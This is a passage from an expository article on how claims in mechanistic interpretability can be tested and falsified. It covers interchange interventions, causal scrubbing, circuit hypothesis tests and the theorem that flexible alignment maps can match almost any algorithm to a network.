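To refute it, one has to show that

$$\forall \ell\, \forall \phi:\ \mathrm{IIA}(\ell,\phi) < 0.95.$$

A failed test rules out only one combination of site and map. If the sites and maps are few enough, a researcher can try them all, as Méloux and colleagues did for every assignment of gates to groups of units in their XOR networks. If no assignment had passed, they would have refuted the claim for that class of maps. If the maps are unrestricted, no result can refute the claim.

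Most research on larger networks falls between these cases. There are too many rotations to try one by one, and a search such as DAS might fail because it missed the right one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* mentions the same problem for alignments that researchers choose by hand, where testing the wrong ones can miss real structure. A successful search is more useful because it turns the open claim into one about a particular subspace, which the researcher can then test on pairs of inputs not used in the search.

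### When is it fair to blame an assumption?

Replacing an auxiliary assumption after a failure is sometimes right, as it was for the AND network. But someone who does this every time can protect any claim. The physicist David Deutsch's answer is that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust it to accommodate whatever results come in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a score for an explanation $E$,

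$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures the complexity of the explanation. They call $E$ hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. A repair is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

Suppose a claim gives each of its predictions a probability of 99%, and one swap contradicts it. That result had a probability of 1%, so it reduces the fit by $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits. One repair is to declare this pair of inputs an exception. With 6,561 possible pairs, as in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, it takes about 12.7 bits to specify which pair is exempt, so the repair adds more bits of complexity than it recovers in fit. Rotating the alignment can improve the score because one angle can correct many failed swaps at once. Not every dispute can be settled this way, since different measures of complexity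 can rank the same explanations differently. But the score does show why the rotation was a discovery about the AND network and a list of exceptions would not have been.

### Causal scrubbing

If a component is irrelevant to a behaviour, changing the component's value should not affect that behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests all such predictions at once. It replaces every activation with one from another input, wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement shouldn't matter, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

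Redwood Research illustrates it with a network that takes three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A records whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D combines them with "or". Component C and the third number are irrelevant. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), so the right answer is true. One run of the test could go as follows:

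1. The hypothesis gives D the value true. Draw another input for which it also gives true, such as (2, 9, 1).
2. For (2, 9, 1), A should be false and B should be true. Draw a separate input that agrees on each, such as (1, 8, 5) for A and (7, 4, 0) for B.
3. A should depend only on the first number. Compute it from the 1 in (1, 8, 5), with the other two numbers taken from a random input. Compute B from the 4 in (7, 4, 0) in the same way.
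4. C should be irrelevant, so take its activation from a random input.
5. Feed these values of A, B and C into D, let the network finish, and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer "true", although hardly anything in the run came from the original input. The experimenter repeats this for many inputs and calculates

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

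where $L$ is the loss, a measure of error. In Redwood Research's first experiment, $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers.

That experiment used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The first claim was that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. On this claim, two heads test whether the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has as many open as closed ones, and the third tests whether a closing parenthesis ever comes too early. Two further claims described how the heads obtain this information. Testing the first claim with one of the others recovered 88% or 84% of the performance, depending on which was added, and testing all three recovered 72%. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was wrong in several subtle ways.

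The second experiment concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The usual account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. Redwood Research revised the account, for example by letting the model compare three consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) instead of one. The revised account recovered 86%.

These percentages are hard to compare because each revision let information through an additional pathway, which removed some replacements from the test. A hypothesis under which everything in the network is relevant allows no replacements and recovers 100%. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis is specific enough to allow many replacements. One of the researchers later commented on the post that they regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers.

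### Wrong hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that translates from English to Spanish, and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article "el" could be recording either profession or gender. Both hypotheses sort the inputs into the same two groups, so they allow the same replacements. Only inputs outside the dataset, such as a sentence about a male nurse, could distinguish them.

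A hypothesis can also pass because it leaves out components that hurt performance on the tested inputs. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs, and has other components that suppress the rule where it would fail. If the experimenter tests only inputs on which the rule works, suppressing it only hurts performance. Scrambling the suppressing components then improves performance, and this gain can hide the fact that the hypothesis also leaves out components that help.

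The third kind of error comes from noise. If two components $X$ and $Y$ add noise to the same sum, the variance of their total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Taking $X$ and $Y$ from unrelated inputs removes the last term. If that term was positive, removing it reduces the network's noise and may improve its performance, even though the hypothesis wrongly treated the two components as independent.

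Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whichever details to a hypothesis change the score most. This can expose important omissions in the hypothesis. It would help with suppression and noise, but no added detail can distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later suggested that this was partly because the method makes explanations look bad, and he thinks they are bad. Another commenter replied that known explanations of networks trained on modular addition had held up quite well under a similar test, so explanations can do well on such tests.

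### Testing whether a circuit does all the work

Researchers who publish a circuit usually imply that it does the job of the whole network, that the rest of the network can't do the job without it, and that it contains nothing unnecessary. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) wrote a statistical test for each of these claims in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

The equivalence test runs the circuit and the full model on the same inputs and counts how often the circuit gets the higher score. A perfect circuit should win about half the time. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the hypothesis under test is

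$$\left| P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac12 \right| < 0.1,$$

so the circuit fails if the data show that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time. This counts wins and ignores their size. A circuit that always scores a tiny bit lower than the model fails, while one that is often far too high and equally often far too low can pass.

The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full model's scores. If they aren't, some relevant information was outside the circuit. The minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. It repeatedly adds a random path to the circuit, then removes one of the new connections, which presumably doesn't matter, and measures how much the score changes. Removing a connection from the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90% of these removals do.

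Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. They knew two exactly, because researchers had made those transformers by compiling programs. The other four came from earlier research on trained models. Two are in GPT-2 small, one for the sentence task with Mary and John and one for completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The last two are in small transformers, one for induction and one for completing the documentation of Python functions.

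| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Passing a test means only that the data didn't show a violation, so a circuit might pass because the test is too weak. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit. The failures are more informative, especially because both compiled programs passed. Removing about half of the connections in the later-year circuit left its behaviour as close to the full model's as before, and about 20% of those in the Mary and John circuit could be removed with little effect.

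All four circuits nevertheless did better than chance. Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the full model. This is good evidence that the connections in the circuits contribute to the behaviour, but not that they are the only ones that do.

The results depended on how Shi and colleagues removed connections. They usually replaced a connection's value with one from an altered input, such as a sentence with the year 1901 instead of 1973. With this method, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This anomaly disappeared when they replaced the values with zeros.

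A failed circuit test also doesn't refute the algorithm associated with the circuit. The failures of the Mary and John circuit show that its list of connections leaves out some that are needed and includes some that aren't. GPT-2 small might still find the name by the published steps, using some of the omitted connections to carry them out. Anyone who defends the algorithm this way has to identify those connections, and researchers can then run the same tests on the new list.

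### Checking every step

Palumbo and colleagues test the steps of an algorithm directly. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. They also require two translations at each step, a decoder that turns the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and an encoder that turns such values back into a state. An interpretation then has to satisfy four axioms, each with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$:

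| | Decoded values match the algorithm's | Network's final output stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm does all steps up to step $i$ | Axiom 1 | Axiom 3 |
| Algorithm does only step $i$ | Axiom 2 | Axiom 4 |

For hierarchical equality, the first step computes the two equalities. In the left column, the decoder should return "left true, right false" from the network's state after this step on the input (A, A, B, C). In the right column, the experimenter encodes "left true, right false" as a state, puts it into the network and checks that the network still outputs "false".

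Both columns are necessary. A decoder, like a probe, might find values that the network never uses, and the right column guards against that. But the right column checks only the final output, which could be correct even if the network's intermediate values differed from the algorithm's. Palumbo and colleagues make the same criticism of interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing, which compare outputs without directly comparing the internal steps.

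The two rows differ because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 50%. With twenty such steps, the chain could be wrong on every input, so researchers have to test the whole chain as well as the individual steps.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to an existing explanation of modular addition and to a new explanation of a small transformer that solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions of the form "this or that", and the network decides whether they can all be true at once. According to the new explanation, the first part of the network identifies the conditions and the second tries the possible combinations of true and false. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that both explanations satisfy the axioms, but they consider the axioms necessary, not always sufficient.

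Counting the test inputs that violate an axiom gives a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$. Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty, since an explanation that fails on 3% of inputs would still pass 100 random tests in a row about one time in twenty. Saying that an explanation satisfies the axioms means little without a value for $\varepsilon$, because every explanation satisfies them if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

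### What does 90% agreement support?

Suppose that a network gives the output an algorithm predicts after 90% of interchange interventions. If there are only two possible answers, some of this agreement could be luck. A network that follows the algorithm on a fraction $p$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest scores

$$p + \tfrac12(1-p),$$

which is 90% when $p$ is 80%. So the score is compatible with a network that does something else entirely on a fifth of the pairs.

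The score may also depend mostly on pairs for which rival algorithms make the same prediction. For example, algorithms A and B might predict the same answer on 85 of 100 pairs. If the network gives that answer on all 85, then matches A on 5 of the remaining pairs and B on the other 10, A scores 90% but B scores 95%. A report of 90% for A therefore needs to include the score of its best rival, or A's score on the pairs where they disagree.

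Where the failures occur also matters. If the failing 10% of cases are spread evenly over all kinds of input, the algorithm may be a good approximation everywhere. If the failures occur whenever the first two objects match, the claim is false for those inputs, and the researcher should restrict it to the others. The restricted claim is new and needs its own test on new inputs.

How much agreement is enough depends partly on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more precise one. Researchers therefore have reason to choose a threshold for each purpose, but they should choose it before seeing the result, because someone who obtains 86% agreement can nearly always think of a purpose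 for which 85% is enough.

Choosing the site after seeing the results causes a similar problem. A network that guesses between two answers gets at least 60 of 100 right about 3% of the time. If a researcher tries 20 independent sites, the chance that at least one reaches 60 is about 44%. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the best site on one set of pairs, writing down the claim and the threshold, and then testing the claim on another set. He and colleagues followed this order when they registered their claims about sets of attention heads.

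Fixing a threshold in advance is not enough if the researcher can change the rest of the test. In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), an independent researcher set four thresholds before analysing a two-layer transformer that processes brackets. The network missed the threshold for behaviour because its average divergence from the proposed algorithm was 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three, but McCann acknowledges that it could not have failed them. The detailed description of the network had been built from the network's own weights, so the weights were certain to match it.

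The two remaining thresholds required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interventions. The original prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding, so this test could not fail. McCann also used the same description to predict effects in networks trained from other random seeds. That test could fail, and the correlations were only between 0.52 and 0.69.

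### Calls for stricter practice

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that this had sometimes produced an illusion of progress. Their main examples were pictures that highlight the parts of an input a network responds to, and studies of single neurons. They wanted researchers to use intuition as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

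Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the network's. An algorithm claim requires explanatory faithfulness. Lee and colleagues think many current claims about features still fall short, because intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once or has different effects on similar inputs.

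Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions it refers to, and the hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, this supports a claim about the effect of that change. It doesn't show that these activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, since other pathways might have the same effect.

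In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the study doesn't show how many of the claims are false.

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers should list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. These are largely the auxiliary assumptions that Duhem's point concerns. For each one, Lin and Liu want papers to provide a test, show how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, or state what finding would count against it.

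Lin and Liu's preprint reports two audits of published papers. In the first, one person examined 10 papers, including searches of the main text. None had a section on identification assumptions, and none included what Lin and Liu count as a falsifiability test, though three included sensitivity analyses. In the second, two people coded 30 papers and also found no such section, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes only from the 10 papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and do not present as representative.

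Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become a formality, but their example of the Mary and John circuit shows how a list could be useful. They would have the circuit's discoverers state first that it includes all the pathways GPT-2 small uses for the task. Shi and colleagues' independence test checks a consequence of this assumption, and the circuit failed the test.

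## Can any algorithm be matched to any network if the matching is flexible enough?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical system implements almost any computation, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. They were attacking the view that a system implements a computation whenever some mapping pairs the system's states with the computation's states in the right order. For example, a rock warming in the sun has a slightly different temperature every second. If we label its first temperature A, its second B, its third A, and so on, the rock "runs" a program that alternates between states A and B, and other labels would make it "run" a different program.

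The philosopher David Chalmers replied that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. A program also determines what would happen from states it doesn't reach in a given run, and the labels on the rock don't specify this. Chalmers also described a program's state as having several components, each of which must correspond to its own part of the system. The parts must affect one another as the components do.

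Causal abstraction seems to make Chalmers's reply precise, and Geiger, Harding and Icard defend it on those grounds in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The alignment map specifies the parts, and interchange interventions test what would happen if one variable had a different value. A network can't pass these tests just by going through a series of states in the right order. But his reply doesn't settle which ways of dividing a system into parts are legitimate, and a flexible enough division brings the problem back.

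### A variable that nothing uses

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit that solves hierarchical equality in an odd way. In a version of it that takes four objects as input, one unit $u$ records whether the left pair matches. Another unit $v$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects:

$$u = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad v = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big).$$

The output copies $v$, and nothing reads $u$, so the stored left equality has no effect on the answer. No unit stores the right equality. The circuit therefore doesn't seem to run the algorithm that computes the two equalities and then compares them.

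Even so, the circuit passes every interchange intervention under the following alignment map, which keeps $u$ and replaces $v$ with whether $u$ and $v$ agree:

$$\phi(u, v) = (z_{\text{left}},\, z_{\text{right}}) = \big(u,\; (u = v)\big).$$

The second variable is true exactly when the right pair matches. The table shows what happens when we copy $z_{\text{left}}$ from a run on (A, C, D, E) into a run on (A, A, B, B).

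| | $u$ | $v$ | $z_{\text{left}}$ | $z_{\text{right}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source (A, C, D, E) | false | true | false | false |
| Base (A, A, B, B) | true | true | true | true |
| Base after the copy | false | false | false | true |

After the copy, we convert the two variables back into values for the units. Since $z_{\text{right}}$ is true, $u$ and $v$ must agree, so $v$ becomes false. The circuit then outputs "false", as the algorithm predicts. If we had copied $u$ by itself, $v$ would have stayed true and the output would not have changed. The alignment map compared the two equalities, and the circuit only passed on the result.

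### Five conditions for a perfect match

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such maps exist very generally. If a network meets five conditions, then every algorithm that solves its task is a causal abstraction of it under some alignment map. The theorem covers the interventions that researchers use in practice, which copy values from one run into another. The conditions are:

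1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that vary continuously.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. For transformers with random weights, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state from which the rest of the network gives that answer. A language model could in theory have words that it can never output, but this seems rare in practice.
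4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these conditions concerns how the network computes its answers. Suppose two networks check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once, one by sorting the list and the other by looking for duplicates. If both met the conditions, each would count as implementing both algorithms.

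### The proof builds a look-up table

The main idea of the proof is that a state which preserves the input contains everything the algorithm could need. Since the inputs form a list, we can number them. Every input also has its own state, so an alignment map can attach the input's number $n(x)$ to that state. For hierarchical equality, one suitable map writes this number into all three blocks:

$$\phi\big(h(x)\big) = \big(n(x),\, n(x),\, n(x)\big).$$

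The first block is supposed to hold the left equality, meaning whether the input's left pair matches. It does so in the sense that anyone who knows the input's number can look up the input and check.

Let (A, A, B, B) be input 42 and (A, C, D, E) be input 17. Copying the first block from the run on input 17 into the run on input 42 gives (17, 42, 42). The three numbers are always the same in an ordinary run, so this combination never occurs in one, and we can translate it back into any state that isn't already in use.

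The combination identifies both the source and the base, so it determines the algorithm's answer, which is "false". By the third condition, at least one state makes the network answer "false". All states close enough to it do so too, because a small change in the state changes the output only slightly. There are more of these states than items on any list, so some are always unused. We pick one, call it $h^*$, and define

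$$\phi^{-1}(17, 42, 42) = h^*.$$

Doing this for every combination gives a map with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). We never had to find anything in the network that resembles a left equality. As with the labels on the rock, we filled in this table by working out each required result and then assigning it, but the table also gives the required result under every intervention.

The fifth condition covers the case where the experimenter copies nothing. The map and its inverse then cancel out, so the network must give the right answer by itself.

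### Random networks that pass

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of alignment map and measured IIA on held-out pairs of inputs. The simplest kind selects individual units. The second is linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search (DAS). The third is a reversible neural network, which can change the state in complicated ways that can be undone exactly.

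The first experiment used a three-layer network that solves hierarchical equality. With linear maps, IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With reversible networks, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier drop had suggested that the network merges the two equalities before the third layer, but that conclusion assumes that a linear map could find the left equality if the network still represented it separately.

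They then tested an untrained network of the same kind, with random weights. In the best of five attempts, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to an untrained network, because it can't solve the task, so this result is purely experimental.

The results were stronger for language models. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second clause repeats the first name or the second. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet reversible networks reached 100% IIA with randomly initialised models of every size, and also aligned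 the algorithm with the two smaller trained models, though less accurately.

A random model's state still differs from sentence to sentence, so it contains the information the map needs. The experimenters train the map on the answers the algorithm predicts, so the map can learn to work out which name comes next and produce a state that makes the random model output that name.

An IIA far above the model's ordinary accuracy suggests that the map is performing part of the computation attributed to the model. When the source and the base are the same sentence, the copy changes nothing, and a random model gives its usual wrong answer. It can follow the algorithm only when the experimenter intervenes with a different source sentence. It therefore makes sense to report IIA and ordinary accuracy together.

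### Held-out pairs and new names

The theorem doesn't show that researchers can learn these maps from limited data, or that the maps work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because constructing it takes perfect knowledge of the network's states and of how the rest of the network responds to them.

The experiments give mixed evidence about whether this matters in practice. The trained maps worked on held-out pairs of inputs, but the IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. A map can therefore pass the usual test on held-out data and still depend on the particular names in its training data.

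For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object in hierarchical equality, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Further experiments suggested that the network's states did contain this identity, and that the reversible network was too small to exploit it. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. The first-object algorithm did show this difficulty, but the other alignments were easy enough to learn that random networks passed.

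### Allowing only linear maps

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. This excludes the map that made the odd circuit pass. To see why, write true as +1 and false as −1, and consider two swaps of the left equality. In the first, both of the base's pairs match and neither of the source's does. In the second, only the base's left pair and the source's right pair match.

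| | Base $(u, v)$ | Source $(u, v)$ | Source minus base | What $v$ must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First swap | (+1, +1) | (−1, +1) | (−2, 0) | fall below 0 |
| Second swap | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | rise above 0 |

When the map is linear, the copy changes the base state by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. That difference is the same in both swaps, so $v$ changes by the same amount each time and can't fall in one case and rise in the other.

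Linear maps were also better at separating trained models from random ones. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. The most flexible reversible network scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before the Pythia model was trained.

The restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each variable in a linear subspace of their states. There are exceptions. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that some of them store a symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a size. As a simplified example, suppose that the first symbol counts fully and the second counts a tenth. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for two symbols, the sequences "a b" and "b a" become

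$$a + 0.1\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad b + 0.1\,a.$$

No subspace holds the second symbol, because the direction of $a$ encodes the second symbol in one sequence and the first symbol in the other. Someone who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for the second symbol.

Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable with such a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. This is some evidence for the restriction, but most studies search only for linear encodings, which weakens it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also feel that the close match between linear IIA and the model's accuracy favours the linear hypothesis, but they say they can't give a formal reason. In some of their experiments, even a linear map had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. Linear maps can also mislead by activating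 a route that the network doesn't normally use.

### Charging for complexity

Another option is to allow any map but to subtract a penalty for its complexity $k$:

$$\text{score}(\phi) = \mathrm{IIA}(\phi) - \lambda\, k(\phi).$$

This would count heavily against look-up tables. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality has 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, so a table that stores the result of swapping the left equality, with one bit for each pair, needs 6,561 bits. A rotation of the network's eight hidden units has 28 angles, which take only 448 bits at 16 bits each.

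The Pythia results suggest that the complexity of the map carries information about the network. When the map was an eight-layer reversible network, IIA was near-perfect throughout the training of the largest model. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, so the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as the model learned the task.

But someone has to choose $\lambda$. If it is too low, a random model with an eight-layer map still passes. If it is too high, the penalty excludes any variable that the network does encode but in a complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to choose, and call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same dispute about how complex a probe may be, and did not resolve it.

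Penalizing complex maps also assumes that the encodings networks use are simple by the chosen measure. The penalty does not prevent a map from performing a missing step of the algorithm when that step is simple. The map for the odd circuit needs only one logical operation, so it receives a smaller penalty than most rotations. Researchers usually propose short, simple algorithms, so a map that runs part of one may receive a very small penalty.

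### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation without restricting the map. They hold that an explanation should let us work out how to control a system and what it would do if things were different. Even a contrived map makes this possible, since it specifies which change to the network will produce each effect in the algorithm. They therefore accept that, under the theorem's conditions, a network implements every algorithm for its task, but they hold that some of these true claims explain nothing.

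They look to generalisation for an explanation. Researchers observe only a small sample of what a system does, and they usually want to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can solve hierarchical equality with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by working out whether the items in each pair are equal and then comparing the two results, and she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, so if she fails, she did not have the general algorithm.

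Some evidence suggests that this approach works for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues, who located variables in models using only linear maps. Locating these variables helped them predict the models' answers on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

Tests on new inputs rule out look-up tables, which have no entries for those inputs. But these tests assume that the network encodes the variable the same way for new and old inputs, so a failed test is ambiguous. For example, the low IIA on sentences with new names could mean that the model handles those names differently, or only that the map overfitted to the old names.

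The kind of new input also affects what a test can rule out. New objects wouldn't expose the odd circuit, because its map works for any objects on which $u$ and $v$ are correct, but a new kind of comparison might. If the circuit learned to judge whether two arrows match, it would have to learn $v$ again, because it has no existing comparison step that could take that judgement as input.

### An abstraction that holds only on some inputs

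Even the simplest possible map can misrepresent a network if the range of inputs is too narrow. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a network with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. An intermediate unit $X_3$ copies $X_1$, and the output $X_5$ copies $X_3$, while $X_2$ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

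The candidate algorithm is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and the output $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. We now match $Y_1$ to the wrong input:

$$Y_1 \leftrightarrow X_2, \qquad Y_2 \leftrightarrow X_3, \qquad Y_3 \leftrightarrow X_5.$$

This passes every test of the intermediate variable. For example, if we set $Y_2$ to 1 when the input is 0, the algorithm outputs 1. If we set $X_3$ to 1 when the inputs are (0, 0), so does the network. The algorithm is therefore a valid abstraction, although it implies that $X_2$ causes the output. The mistake shows only when the two inputs differ:

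| $(X_1, X_2)$ | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Requiring the map to be linear or penalizing its complexity would not help here, because the map only pairs each variable with one unit. The post's author thinks the definitions in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* have the same problem.

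One commenter suggested restricting the explanation to cases where $X_1 = X_2$. This seems useful in general, since networks do learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. The author replied that this restriction would make the predictions correct but not the explanation, because $X_2$ still wouldn't be the cause.

Another commenter pointed out that any abstraction can fail when the range of inputs is extended. For any network and any set of inputs, one can describe a second network that behaves identically on that set and differently on one further input. The author agreed, but said that in the puzzle's example the network stays the same, and the explanation is wrong about how the network produces the outputs that the explanation gets right.

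Researchers can fix this by using inputs in which the two properties vary separately, such as a sentence about a male nurse, which separates profession from gender. But they first have to suspect that the properties are linked.

### Forbidding the map to compute

In both the look-up table and the odd circuit, the map performs some of the computation attributed to the network. An obvious reply is to allow an alignment map to translate the network's variables but not to carry out steps of the algorithm.

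This would exclude both cases, but it is hard to state as a rule. A rotation also computes something, since each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the network's units. We accept rotations because they seem only to re-express what is already there. In the odd circuit, the map's one operation also recovers something already there, since $u$ and $v$ together determine whether the right pair matches.

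One way to restrict the matching is to count only variables that the next layer could use immediately. A layer typically starts by taking weighted sums of the units before it, so it can immediately use any variable that a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this as a reason why linear maps seem plausible in both neuroscience and machine learning. The restriction assumes that a network stores its variables in a form that is ready to use. A network might instead decode a variable over several layers before using it, and this rule would then miss the variable in its encoded form.

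Geiger, Harding and Icard do not adopt such a rule. They agree that many people would deny that the odd circuit runs the two-step algorithm, but they attribute this to intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In their view, excluding the circuit by definition would require something beyond control and prediction, such as a theory of which parts of a system are natural or of what its states represent. If any map counts, the bare claim that a network implements an algorithm is true of every network that meets the theorem's conditions, so it can't be falsified for those networks. A claim about how the network will behave in new cases can still be tested.

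### Keeping the blocks separate

The restrictions so far limit how complicated a map may be. Another kind limits which parts of the state it may combine. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (preprint, October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger start with a state already divided into blocks, each holding one variable of a valid abstraction, and ask which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks.

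Their answer is that one may transform the contents of each block in any reversible way, however non-linear, and may also rearrange the coordinates as long as one keeps track of where each block has gone. Any change that mixes information between blocks breaks at least one abstraction. For two binary variables, an example of such mixing is

$$T(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 \oplus x_2,\; x_2),$$

where $\oplus$ is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Consider the intervention that sets $x_1$ to 0. In the new coordinates $(y_1, y_2)$, it has to set $y_1$ to whatever value $y_2$ currently has. It no longer sets one part of the state to a fixed value, and recovering $x_1$ now requires both coordinates.

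Apart from negation and the order of the variables, this is the same operation as the map for the odd circuit. If we treat $u$ and $v$ as separate blocks, that map mixes them, so it falls outside the class that Zaghw and colleagues identify. Their result therefore gives us a reason to distrust the map, regardless of whether it is non-linear or complicated.

The guarantee concerns all abstractions on the given blocks, so a particular abstraction may still hold when a map mixes the blocks. Suppose the first block contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, its variable is $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and a map flips both units whenever a unit $x_3$ from the other block is 1. This mixes the blocks, but flipping both units doesn't change whether they differ, so the variable keeps its value. Showing that a map mixes blocks therefore doesn't by itself refute the abstraction the map supports.

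This approach assumes that the network's representation is made up of blocks and that we know what they are. The theorem doesn't show how to find them, and if someone used an unrestricted map to choose the blocks, the theorem would preserve that choice too. Training methods are more promising if researchers have proved that different models trained with them learn the same blocks, up to changes within each block. The blocks would then follow from stated assumptions about the data, so the analyst could not choose them to suit an algorithm.

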